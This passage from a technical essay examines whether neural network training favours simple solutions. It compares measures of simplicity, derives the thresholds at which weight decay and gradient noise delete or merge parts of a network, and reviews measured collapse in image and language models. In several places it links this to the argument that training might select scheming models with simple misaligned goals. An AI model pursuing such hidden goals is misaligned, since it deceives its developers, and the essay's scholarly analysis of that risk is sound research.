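Here n is the number of training examples. Researchers choose the strength of the pull, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that even the exact definition requires choosing the size of the neighbourhood. Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates closely track compressibility in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they warn that the estimates are sensitive to such settings and probably differ from the true values.

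The coefficient leaves out the constant c, so one solution can have a higher coefficient than another even if it has a larger volume around it at every tolerance of practical interest. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume itself, which takes fewer samples. Neither quantity accounts for running time.

### Three networks and five rankings

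Three invented networks show how much the choice of measure matters.

The lookup table stores 1,000 random entries, each +1 or −1. Every entry has its own input wire and weight, so the network has 1,000 weights of size 1.

The long-running program is a network that applies the same 200 weights a billion times. Suppose it takes 200 bits to write down and no faster way to compute its answer exists. Suppose also that each weight has size 5 and must be exactly right, because errors build up.

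The sensor rule averages the readings of 10,000 thermometers after reversing the sign of 30 that have faulty wiring. The network gives each reading a weight of 1/10,000, or -1/10,000 if the thermometer is faulty. In the training data, all the thermometers give the same reading once the signs are corrected.

| Measure | Lookup table | Long-running program | Sensor rule | Order, simplest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
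| Parameters in use | 1,000 | 200 | 10,000 | program, table, rule |
| Description length (bits) | about 1,000 | 200 | about 340 | program, rule, table |
| Circuit size (gates) | about 500 | over a billion | about a million | table, rule, program |
| Weight norm | 32 | 71 | 0.01 | rule, table, program |
| Local learning coefficient | 500 | 100 | 0.5 | rule, program, table |

Nearly all random tables need about 1,000 bits, because there are too few shorter programs to describe them all. Listing 30 thermometers out of 10,000 takes about 291 bits, and averaging their readings might take another 50. A circuit for the table only has to join the 500 or so wires that carry positive entries. Adding up 10,000 eight-bit readings takes about a million gates, and a circuit for the program needs at least one gate for each of the program's billion steps.

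Each weight in the table and in the program affects the training loss separately, so the learning coefficient of each is half its number of weights. In the sensor rule, only one combination of the weights affects the training loss, because the thermometers always agree. If the thermometers varied independently, the sensor rule's coefficient would be 5,000 and it would rank last.

Each measure ranks the three networks differently, and each network is the simplest on at least one measure. "Training favours simple solutions" could therefore mean that training favours any of the three. Someone who thinks of simplicity as description length would expect the program, but pressure towards a small norm would favour the sensor rule and disfavour the program most.

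### Why the language matters

Even if description length is the only measure, the order depends on the language used. A new language could use the single bit 0 to mean "this particular lookup table" and the bit 1 to introduce a program in the old language. The table's description would shrink to one bit, and the other two would grow by one bit each. From shortest to longest, the order would then be table, program, rule, which differs from every order above.

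The usual reply is that changing the language changes the length of a description by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert between any two general-purpose languages. Here, translating the new language into the old one takes about 1,000 extra bits, because the translator has to include the table. That hardly matters for algorithms that take millions of bits, and Musat's theorem concerns the limit in which the complexity grows without bound. But Musat accepts that, on finite data, someone could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity.

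The simplicity argument is about finite differences in simplicity between goals. A constant of 1,000 bits could reverse a difference of 10 bits but not a difference of 10,000 bits. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants can be ignored.

Nobody would use a language with a special command for a random table, but it is less obvious which language is the natural one for goals. A language based on physics would have a short word for hydrogen and a very long definition of a threat. Carlsmith suggests that people find "threat" the simpler concept because threats mattered more in their evolution. A network's concepts may likewise depend on what it was trained on.

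Carlsmith suspects that computer scientists often assume "simplicity realism", his term for the view that there is one objective simplicity which all the measures track imperfectly. He notes that different measures often agree, but this could have many explanations, and he does not want to rely on the assumption. Without it, anyone who says that training favours simplicity has to specify which kind they mean.

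Carlsmith has a similar doubt about the Levin bound, which some researchers cite as a reason to expect simple functions. Under this theorem, the probability of getting a function from random weights falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. But the description may use the probability distribution over weights, in which case likely functions automatically have short descriptions. If so, we learn little from the theorem about neural networks in particular. Carlsmith finds experiments more informative when they fix a practical measure independently, such as how well a standard method compresses a function's outputs. The experiments he cites found that random weights produce compressible functions more often.

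### Does the argument need simple models to generalise?

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection to appeals to simplicity in deep learning. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, such as all the functions a given network could compute. A class is simple if it has low capacity, which roughly means that its models cannot fit arbitrary data. A theorem shows that if the capacity is finite and there is enough data, every model in the class will probably do about as well on new data as in training. This holds even for a low-capacity class made up entirely of complicated models.

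Modern networks do not meet the theorem's condition. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, and the networks still learned the labels almost perfectly. A class that can fit random labels is not simple in the classical sense, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real.

According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the newer explanations of this success have three steps. First, training favours some of the models that fit the data perfectly over others. Second, the favoured models are simple, meaning they have a small norm, a smooth shape or a short description. Third, simple models generalise well. There is good evidence for the first step in some cases; for linear models, SGD provably finds the solution with the smallest norm. But they know of no theorem that supports the third step for individual models the way the classical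 theorem does for classes of models. They argue that the word "simple" makes a substantial assumption sound like an application of Occam's razor.

They consider two possible exceptions. Some theorems use the norm of a trained network to limit its error on new data, but these theorems are about the class of all networks with small norms. Other theorems apply to a single compressed network, but they give useful limits only if we assume in advance that the models which fit real data are compressible.

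The argument about schemers concerns which model training selects, and training could select simple models even if they generalised badly. The argument therefore doesn't require a theorem linking simplicity to generalisation, and the lack of one doesn't undermine an experiment which finds that weight decay leads to one solution rather than another. It is a problem for anyone who infers from the success of deep learning that training favours simple models, on the grounds that networks generalise and simple models are the ones that generalise. Hubinger reasons partly this way when he says that networks generalise well because they are simple, not because they are fast.

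The objection to the name does apply here. Someone might show that weight decay lowers the norm, call this a preference for simplicity, and then observe that "make paperclips" is a simpler goal than "do what the developers want". This argument uses "simplicity" to mean small weights and then uses "simpler" to mean having a shorter description. In the example above, the network with the smallest norm did not have the shortest description.

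## Working out what weight decay and gradient noise remove

Weight decay and gradient noise can both drive a network into a symmetric state, in which neurons vanish or become identical, or weight matrices lose rank. In simple models, one can calculate how strongly the data must support a part of the network for that part to survive. This calculation identifies the quantity that determines which parts the two effects remove.

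### The mirror theorem

Ziyin's theorem applies to any loss that has the same value at a setting of the weights and at its reflection in a mirror. The mirror is a flat surface through the origin of the space of all weights. For a swap of two weights, it is the set of points where the two are equal. Any setting θ consists of a point p on the mirror plus a step of length d straight out from it, along a unit vector n:

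$$\theta = p + d\,n, \qquad \text{reflection of } \theta = p - d\,n$$

For the weights 3 and 1 in the first section's example, p is (2, 2) and d² is 2. The theorem also covers swapping two whole neurons, which exchanges several pairs of weights at once.

When the weights are on the mirror, the gradient never points away from it. The loss L is the same at d and −d, so its slope in that direction is zero at d = 0. The symmetry holds for each training example, so the same is true for every batch, and gradient noise can't push the weights off the mirror either.

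The mirror also contains the points with smaller norm. By Pythagoras, ‖θ‖² = ‖p‖² + d², so moving from θ to p reduces the penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² by γd²/2, where γ is the strength of weight decay. The move lowers the total of loss and penalty if

$$\gamma > \frac{2\,[L(p) - L(\theta)]}{d^2}$$

Suppose that making the weights 3 and 1 equal raises the loss by 0.05. Any γ above 0.05 then makes the symmetric point better overall. (Ziyin leaves the ½ out of the penalty, which halves the critical value.)

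The theorem's strongest claim is that, above some critical γ, every minimum of the total lies on the mirror. The proof assumes a limit on how sharply the loss can curve downwards. Strong enough decay outweighs that curvature everywhere, making the total bowl-shaped with only one minimum. If that minimum were off the mirror, its reflection would be a second minimum, so it must lie on the mirror.

Decay that strong would ruin a real network, because the single lowest point has to lie on all of the network's mirrors at once. In the first section's network of two tanh neurons, that puts both neurons at zero. At realistic strengths, the inequality above is more informative. It compares how much the fit worsens with how much the norm shrinks, for one mirror at a time.

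Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, tested how hard it is for a network to leave a symmetric state during training. They made some of the hidden neurons identical in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, then trained it. Neither SGD nor Adam could separate the identical neurons, and the training loss got stuck. They then added a small fixed random number to each weight inside the loss, so that the symmetric states no longer coincided with small norms. After this, the number of neurons that started out identical no longer affected the final result.

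### What each symmetry removes

Rescaling symmetry leads to weights of zero. If two weights u and w affect the output only through their product, the loss is unchanged by reflection across the line u = w or the line u = −w, and these lines meet only where both weights are zero. Ziyin concludes that weight decay can produce sparsity, meaning that many weights are exactly zero.

Rotation symmetry leads to low rank. It arises when one can rotate the output of one matrix and undo the rotation in the next, as with the query and key matrices of an attention layer. Every direction then has its own mirror symmetry, so weight decay can remove directions one at a time. Ziyin trained transformers made of only one or two attention layers on a simple regression task. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the query and key matrices, and within each layer the two ranks fell together.

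Permutation symmetry leads to identical neurons, which need not be near zero. Ziyin gives the example of two weights whose sum should be 1. With a little weight decay, both settle just below ½, because ½ and ½ have a smaller sum of squares than 1 and 0.

### A weight made of two factors

The smallest model in which weight decay deletes something has two weights, u and w, and a target s for their product:

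$$\tfrac12 (uw - s)^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(u^2 + w^2)$$

A neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight behaves like this when its activation function is close to a straight line. The signal s is the value the product would take without decay.

Call the product c. Many pairs of weights give the same c, and weight decay selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Since (|u| − |w|)² is never negative, u² + w² is at least 2|uw|, and the two are equal when |u| = |w|. The cheapest way to produce c therefore costs γ|c|, and the problem becomes

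$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac12 (c - s)^2 + \gamma |c|$$

A penalty on absolute values is called an L1 penalty, and statisticians use it to set weak coefficients exactly to zero. For a positive c, the slope of this expression is c − s + γ, which is zero at c = s − γ. If s is smaller than γ, the slope is positive for every positive c, so the minimum is at zero. For a positive signal, the solution is

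$$uw = \max(s - \gamma,\ 0)$$

With γ = 0.1, a signal of 1.0 survives as 0.9, and a signal of 0.04 disappears completely.

Decay on a single weight has no such threshold. Minimising ½(c − s)² + (γ/2)c² gives c = s/(1 + γ), so a signal of 0.04 shrinks only to 0.036. The squared penalty is very flat near zero, so it cannot cancel even a weak pull from the data. In the product model, the pull on u is proportional to w, so it weakens as the weights shrink, and below the threshold decay always drives both weights to zero.

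Ziyin shows that every mirror symmetry has this property. Near a mirror, both the change in the loss and the extra penalty grow with the square of the distance d. In terms of z = d², both grow in proportion to z, so the penalty is an L1 penalty on z.

ReLU neurons behave the same way, although one can rescale them only by positive factors. The smallest penalty that rescaling can give a neuron is γ times the product of its outgoing weight's size and the norm of its incoming weights. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes the matching result for attention layers, where decay on two matrices acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. Each singular value measures the product's strength in one independent direction. Directions with weak signals disappear, which lowers the product's rank.

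More factors make the effect stronger. If a number x is the product of K weights, the smallest weight-decay penalty for producing it is (Kγ/2)|x|^(2/K). For K = 3 the exponent is 2/3, so the penalty rises more steeply near zero than an L1 penalty does. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train image classifiers with very few non-zero weights.

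### How noise shrinks a weight

Gradient noise can also remove parts of a network, even without weight decay. Chen and colleagues define an invariant set as a set of weight settings that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of batches. The symmetric states are invariant sets. An invariant set is stochastically attractive if, for any distance and any small probability, SGD that starts close enough to the set has less than that probability of ever moving further away than that distance.

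Noise that averages to zero can attract weights in this way because it multiplies them. Suppose each weight grows or shrinks by half at each step, with equal probability. Its expected value stays the same, but one step up and one step down multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After many steps, a few weights are huge and nearly all the others are close to zero.

Near a symmetric state, both the average gradient and the noise are roughly proportional to the distance from it. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a weight θ near zero by a process called geometric Brownian motion:

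$$d\theta = \mu\,\theta\,dt + \zeta\,\theta\,dB$$

Here μ is the rate at which the data make the weight grow, ζ is the size of the noise, and dB is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The logarithm of the weight follows

$$d(\log\theta) = \left(\mu - \frac{\zeta^2}{2}\right)dt + \zeta\,dB$$

The extra term comes from the curvature of the logarithm. For a small relative change x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. The random part of x averages to zero, but its square averages ζ²dt, so the noise lowers the logarithm at an average rate of ζ²/2. If μ is less than ζ²/2, the logarithm drifts towards minus infinity, so the weight shrinks towards zero.

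Chen and colleagues apply this to a network with two layers and no activation function, which learns from the noisy outputs of a simpler "teacher" network. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the noise in the labels and the starting weights both line up with the patterns in the data, and that the two layers start with equal strength. The problem then splits into independent patterns, each with its own signal s. If w is the weight that each layer gives to a pattern, then

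$$dw = w\,(s - w^2)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta}\,\zeta\,w\,dB$$

where η is the learning rate, ζ is now the size of the noise in the labels, and one unit of time is 1/η steps. Near zero, the weight grows at rate s, and the square of the noise is ηζ². The network therefore never learns a pattern with

$$s < \frac{\eta\,\zeta^2}{2}$$

With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.05.

Above the threshold, noise weakens a pattern without deleting it. In the long run, the learned strength w² averages s − ηζ²/2, which has the same form as s − γ. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, throughout training, the average follows the path that a squared penalty of strength ηζ²/2 would produce.

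The table compares what survives with a decay of γ = 0.1 and with noise at these settings.

| Signal | Single weight with decay | Product with decay | Product with noise (long-run average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.08 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |

When weight decay and gradient noise act together, their thresholds roughly add. Ziyin treats SGD near a mirror as repeated multiplication by a random factor, and collapse occurs when the logarithm of that factor is negative on average. For small steps, collapse requires s to be below about γ + ηζ²/2, which is 0.15 at the settings in the table.

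Ziyin also checked that symmetry is responsible. In an ordinary linear regression with 200 inputs, SGD without weight decay set no coefficients exactly to zero at any learning rate. When Ziyin replaced each coefficient with a product of two weights, higher learning rates produced sparser solutions. In a second experiment, a product of two 200 × 200 matrices lost rank as the noise increased, but it kept full rank once Ziyin added a fixed connection that broke the symmetry.

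### Where noise is too weak to cause collapse

The argument from the logarithm works best in one dimension. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, give a condition for several dimensions. Noise alone pulls two neurons together only if its total strength across all the directions in which they could differ is less than twice its strength along the line between them. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the logarithm of their distance drifts at a rate of (k − 2)ζ²/2. The drift is inward when k = 1, zero when k = 2 and outward when k is 3 or more.

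Two neurons with 1,000 incoming weights each can differ in more than 1,000 directions. Noise alone can merge them only if more than half of its total strength lies along the single line that separates them. Otherwise, weight decay or the average gradient has to pull them together.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, also studied networks without activation functions, but found that noise plays a smaller part. If the labels are free of errors, gradient noise fades as the network finishes learning a pattern, and the pattern's final strength is the same as it would be without noise. In their simulations, the networks still learned patterns from the strongest to the weakest, but more slowly. Their formulas for noisy labels assume a small learning rate, and a small learning rate also makes Chen and colleagues'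 threshold low. Together, the two analyses suggest that noise deletes weak patterns mainly when the learning rate is high and the noise persists.

### Saddles and drops in the learning rate

A saddle is a point where the loss is flat but falls in at least one direction. In the product model without decay, u = w = 0 is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights grow together. Noise of constant size would help a network leave such a point. But gradient noise disappears at a symmetric state and is weak nearby, so it only multiplies the network's small distance from that state by random factors. If the noise is strong enough, the typical distance shrinks even though the average gradient step points outwards.

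Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has two valleys and a peak between them at θ = 0. The loss is ¼(θ² − μ)² with μ = 1.5, and the noise is proportional to θ, with its strength set by ζ. Simulated runs settled in the valleys when ζ was 0.1 but collapsed onto the peak when ζ was 2.5. The switch occurs at ζ = √(2μ), about 1.73.

Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, so a pattern that noise was deleting can start to grow again, but only from the size to which noise has shrunk it. Suppose the signal is 0.04 and ζ is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight falls by 0.01 per unit of time on average, or by about 100 over 100,000 steps. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the logarithm rises by 0.035 per unit of time. But each unit now takes 100 steps, so the weight needs about 286,000 steps to regain its original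 size, and training may well end before then.

Stronger patterns either never collapse, or recover sooner. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why a long early period at a high learning rate helps networks generalise, since the weakest patterns are often errors in the training data. They also found that image networks had fewer distinct neurons after longer periods at a high learning rate.

### Weights that receive no gradient

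A weight that the data don't act on at all decays exponentially, as the first section explained. AdamW's update gives the rate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here m̂ is a running average of the weight's gradient, v̂ is a running average of the squared gradient, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the decay coefficient. If the gradient is zero, only the last term remains, and after t steps the weight has shrunk by a factor of

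$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003, weight decay of λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, and about 5% of the weight remains. If the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over the same period, the exponent is −1.5, and 22% remains. Weight decay shrinks the weight at the same rate whatever the weight used to do, which matters for goals that training stops exercising.

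### How Adam changes the thresholds

Adam and AdamW complicate this because they divide each gradient by its own recent size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient does not decay like an unused one. If a weight's gradient is always 0.000001, the running averages give a ratio of nearly 1, the same as for a gradient that is always 1. The weight then takes full steps of size η, which balance the decay only when the weight reaches a size of 1/λ, or 10 in this example. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) derives the same limit on the size of AdamW's weights.

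Under AdamW, whether a rarely used weight survives depends on how often training uses it and hardly at all on how much it helps each time. Suppose that a weight receives a gradient once every k steps, always with the same sign, and that Adam uses its usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999. The largest size the weight can maintain is about 1 for k = 100 and about 0.03 for k = 10,000. The size of the gradient cancels out of both results unless it is close to Adam's ε.

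Adam's division also weakens the mechanism that deletes weak products. Under SGD, the pull on u fades as w shrinks. Adam divides by the size of that pull, so its steps stay large until the gradient is close to ε. In a simple example from Xu and colleagues, a weight has to move from −1 to 1, and the loss depends on an odd power of it, such as its cube. With ordinary gradient steps that are not too large, the weight never gets past zero, because its gradient vanishes there. When they divide out the vanishing factor, the weight reaches 1.

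Calculations of AdamW's effective penalty support the same conclusion. A weight stops changing when the gradient and weight-decay terms in its update cancel. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* reports that, without noise, the points where this happens are approximately those of a squared penalty with γ = ελ. With the common values ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1, γ is only 10⁻⁹. Xu and colleagues obtain a similar result for a related method, in which the part of the penalty that sets weights exactly to zero is proportional to ε.

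With noisy batches, √v̂ stays above zero even after training settles, and the effective penalty γ is about λ√v̂. If λ is 0.1 and √v̂ is 0.001, γ is about 0.0001. Because √v̂ differs between parameters, AdamW has no single threshold for the whole network. Collapse can still happen. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* reports a toy experiment in which a product of two matrices reached a low-rank solution under AdamW.

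Ramachandran and Sra derived a condition under which AdamW keeps a pair of nearly identical neurons close together, and measured it in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. The condition held at 50 to 62% of the points they checked, and the average movement was towards the symmetric state at 63 to 74% of them. Sudden instabilities in training repeatedly interrupted the merging.

### Signal strength and description length

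The thresholds compare a signal with γ or with ηζ²/2, and an unused weight disappears because it has no signal at all. Description length appears in none of these tests. Chen and colleagues' result for a single neuron shows what a signal consists of. If the neuron has one input x and should output y, and its activation function has slope 1 at zero, then noise can hold it at zero whenever

$$\frac{\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

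The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line through the origin that best fits the data. It measures how strongly the answer varies with the input over the whole training set.

Two tables with a million entries show how weight decay differs from a penalty on description length. Every entry is +1 or −1, and the network has a separate product of two weights for each. One table records coin flips, and nothing much shorter than a million bits can describe it. The other records the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate. Changing an entry from +1 to −1 changes the sign of its signal but not the size, so weight decay treats the two tables exactly alike.

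A simple rule can even disappear while a complicated one survives. Suppose that a rule applies to a fraction p of the training examples and should then add 1 to the output. The average loss with decay is

$$\tfrac{p}{2}(uw - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(u^2 + w^2)$$

and the solution is uw = max(1 − γ/p, 0). The rule survives only if p is greater than γ. Take γ = 0.001 and a network that learns from dates spread evenly over the calendar. A rule about 29 February takes a few words to write, but it applies to one date in 1,461, so p is about 0.0007 and decay deletes it. A list of 50 arbitrary product codes is much longer. If each code appears in 2% of the examples, every entry keeps 95% of its value.

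Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, found that rarity matters in a similar way when neurons have to separate. They trained two ReLU neurons on a task that needs only one direction, and weight decay steadily closed the angle δ between the neurons. They then switched to a task with another short rule, outputting the input's distance from the origin. This task requires the neurons to point in opposite directions, but only inputs that activate one neuron and not the other push them apart, and these make up a fraction δ/π of all inputs.

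In one comparison, training on the exact average gradient separated the neurons. Four runs of SGD from the same starting point never drew an input that would have separated them. Their error stayed at about 0.6, and separation would have brought it below 0.4. Zhao and colleagues proved that after enough training on the first task, SGD will probably fail to learn the new rule for a number of steps that grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. The new rule was no harder to describe than the old one, but the inputs SGD needed to learn it had become too rare.

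There is a good case that these effects still favour simplicity in some sense, because dividing a job among more parts leaves each part with a weaker signal. A general rule that covers a million inputs receives a signal from all of them, while each entry in a table that does the same job receives a millionth of that signal. With γ = 0.001, the rule keeps 99.9% of its value and the whole table disappears.

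Redundant neurons disappear too, even when each would be useful on its own. Suppose one neuron computes exactly the feature a task needs, with a signal of 1, and a second computes a feature whose correlation with the first is 0.9. With γ = 0.1, the second neuron alone would settle at 0.8. When both are present, the first settles at 0.9 and the second receives a signal of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the second neuron decays to zero.

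Neurons can also merge when neither is better than the other. If two ReLU neurons are active on the same inputs, only the sum of their contributions matters, and the weight decay penalty for producing that sum is smallest when both point in the same direction. Two such neurons of size 1 at an angle of 60° have a total penalty of 2γ, and parallel neurons could replace them with a total penalty of 1.73γ.

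Among the measures in the previous section, this is closest to parameter simplicity, since the network does the same job with fewer distinct parts. This case also best fits the simplicity premise, which concerns solutions that perform equally well. The neurons at 60° and their parallel replacements give the same outputs on those inputs, so only the penalty favours one pair over the other. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, so it would favour the parallel pair even if that pair took more bits to write down.

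## Measuring how much collapse happens in trained networks

The thresholds in the previous section predict which parts of a simple model will vanish or merge, but not how much of a real network will. Researchers have measured this by counting distinct neurons in image classifiers and calculating the rank of weight matrices in language models. Some layers of the image classifiers had collapsed heavily. But in language models of about a billion parameters, trained with the usual amount of weight decay, the attention matrices kept nearly all their rank.

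### Counting distinct neurons

Chen and colleagues describe each neuron by a list w of its incoming and outgoing weights. They measure the distance between two neurons in the same layer by

$$D(w_i, w_j) = \frac{2\,\|w_i - w_j\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2 + \|w_j\|^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical neurons and 2 for neurons whose weights are at right angles. Two long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so in a layer without collapse most distances are close to 2. In layers with strong collapse, a second peak forms near 0 as training goes on.

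To count the independent neurons in a layer, they discard vanished neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights are below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They then group the remaining neurons, treating two as identical if the distance between their weights is less than 10% of their norms. For neurons with equal norms, this means an angle of less than about 6°. If 100 neurons in a layer of 512 have vanished and the rest form 200 groups, the layer has 200 independent neurons, or 39% of the total.

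This count misses some kinds of redundancy. A neuron whose weights are the sum of two other neurons' weights may add nothing new, but it isn't close to either of them. Rank can reveal this kind of overlap.

### Several meanings of rank

The algebraic rank of a matrix is how many of its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) are not zero. It is a poor measure of collapse in trained networks, because small singular values are rarely exactly zero. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that every attention-head matrix in GPT-2 small, an early language model, has rank 64, the highest possible.

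Researchers therefore measure how evenly the strength is spread. If σᵢ are the singular values, σ₁ is the largest and pᵢ is each one's share of their sum, two common measures are

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* instead uses a pseudo-rank, the share of singular values, taken from largest to smallest, needed to reach 95% of the sum of them all. The measures can give very different results for the same matrix, as three invented matrices with 100 singular values each show.

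| Singular values | Algebraic rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Pseudo-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of size 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| One of size 10, 99 of size 1 | 100 | 88 | 2 | 95% |
| 50 of size 1, 50 of size 0.01 | 100 | 53 | 50 | 48% |

A single strong direction can bring the stable rank down to 2, even though the other 99 are still in use. *Spectral Weight Decay* prefers effective rank for this reason. In its experiments, cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved a language model's quality, but cutting further sharply reduced it.

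The rank of a network's weights also differs from the rank of its activations, the numbers it computes while running. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found low stable ranks for the query, key and value activations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This doesn't show that the weights have low rank, because a full-rank matrix gives low-rank outputs when its inputs vary in only a few directions.

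### Finding out what lowered the rank

Low rank in a finished network does not show that weight decay or gradient noise caused it. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, and found that the effective rank of nearly all their weight matrices fell during training. In one small experiment, the effective rank fell even without weight decay.

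Researchers therefore vary one setting at a time. Yunis raised the decay coefficient from 0 to 0.1 for the image classifier, which used SGD, and from 0 to 10 for the other networks, which used AdamW. Stronger decay lowered the rank further in every network, up to the point where it shrank all the weights towards zero. Yunis also deleted the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except those of the final layer. The networks still performed almost as well as before, which means that many directions contributed little even though they had not vanished.

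A sweep over weight decay shows that decay lowers the rank, but not whether it does so through symmetry. Ziyin and colleagues remove symmetries by adding small fixed random numbers to the weights inside the loss, and their method provides a control. If symmetry is the cause, a network trained with both weight decay and these added numbers should keep its rank.

They applied this to a ResNet-18 image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. In the ordinary network, 70% of the directions in its final features had almost no strength. Removing the symmetries reduced this to 0% and raised the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the features from 22.2% to about 32%. In another experiment, a small network learned ten versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. Its rank and accuracy gradually fell, but both held up when they removed the symmetries.

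The drop from 70% to 0% probably overstates the effect. A matrix of fixed random numbers has full rank, so few of the modified network's directions would have near-zero strength even if it had learned nothing. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that symmetry had been limiting the network.

Removing symmetries barely changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on labelled images. Either little collapse occurred, or the lost parts were not needed. Ziyin and colleagues name large language models as a possible next application.

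### Image classifiers in 2023

The most detailed counts of collapsed neurons come from two image classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained in 2023. One was VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into 10 classes. The other was a ResNet-18, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In both networks, the team replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. They did this because ReLU's rescaling symmetry allows two redundant neurons to have weights of very different sizes, and the distance measure would not identify such neurons as copies.

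After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. The team sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone and found the same groups in the outgoing weights, as we would expect if whole neurons had merged. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where layer width doubles from 256 to 512, and most of the extra neurons were redundant.

Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise, but every run also used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0005. Under SGD, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times this coefficient, so raising the learning rate tenfold also raises the decay tenfold over the same number of steps. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of decay.

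Changing the batch size is a cleaner test, because at a fixed learning rate it changes the noise but not the decay. According to the theory, halving the batch size should affect the noise threshold in the same way as doubling the learning rate. But in the experiments, the number of independent neurons rose and fell irregularly as the batch size changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because training draws batches without replacement and randomly alters the images.

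Another experiment kept the learning rate fixed and gave random wrong labels to a fraction of each batch. More wrong labels led to more collapse. This is better evidence that noise contributes to collapse than the learning-rate results are, though wrong labels also weaken the average signal.

Long periods at a high learning rate caused further collapse even after the networks had stopped improving on their training data. The training loss had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons was lower at 20,000 steps and lower still at 40,000. This is close to the situation in the simplicity premise, where training moves towards the more compressed of several solutions that perform equally well.

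Residual connections make collapse harder. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so a neuron in the later layer can vanish only if its counterpart in the earlier layer also vanishes, and two neurons can merge only if their counterparts also merge. The connections in a ResNet-18 skip two layers at a time, and the share of independent neurons rises and falls from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to these stricter conditions. In transformers, residual connections go around whole blocks, so the hidden neurons and attention heads inside a block can still collapse under the ordinary conditions.

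### Weight decay in attention layers

Collapse can arise differently in language models, because their attention layers multiply pairs of matrices directly. The product of the query and key matrices determines which earlier words the model draws on, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what information it takes from them.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* considers a loss L that depends on two matrices A and B only through their product. Adding weight decay gives

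$$L(AB^\top) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

As mentioned earlier, this acts like a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which is called its nuclear norm. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any A and B:

$$\|AB^\top\|_* \le \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

where the left-hand side is the nuclear norm. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, meaning that the two matrices are balanced.

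Weight decay itself produces this balance. Let G be the gradient of L with respect to the product. When training comes to rest, GB + λA = 0 and GᵀA + λB = 0. Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives

$$\lambda A^\top A = -A^\top G B, \qquad \lambda B^\top B = -B^\top G^\top A$$

The right-hand sides are transposes of each other, and the left-hand sides are symmetric, so AᵀA and BᵀB are equal. At such a point, the weight decay penalty on the two matrices equals a nuclear-norm penalty of strength λ on their product. In idealised gradient descent with very small steps, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training ends.

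The same work tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, trained with AdamW on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The experimenters varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. A coefficient of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of both products compared with no decay, and stronger decay lowered it further.

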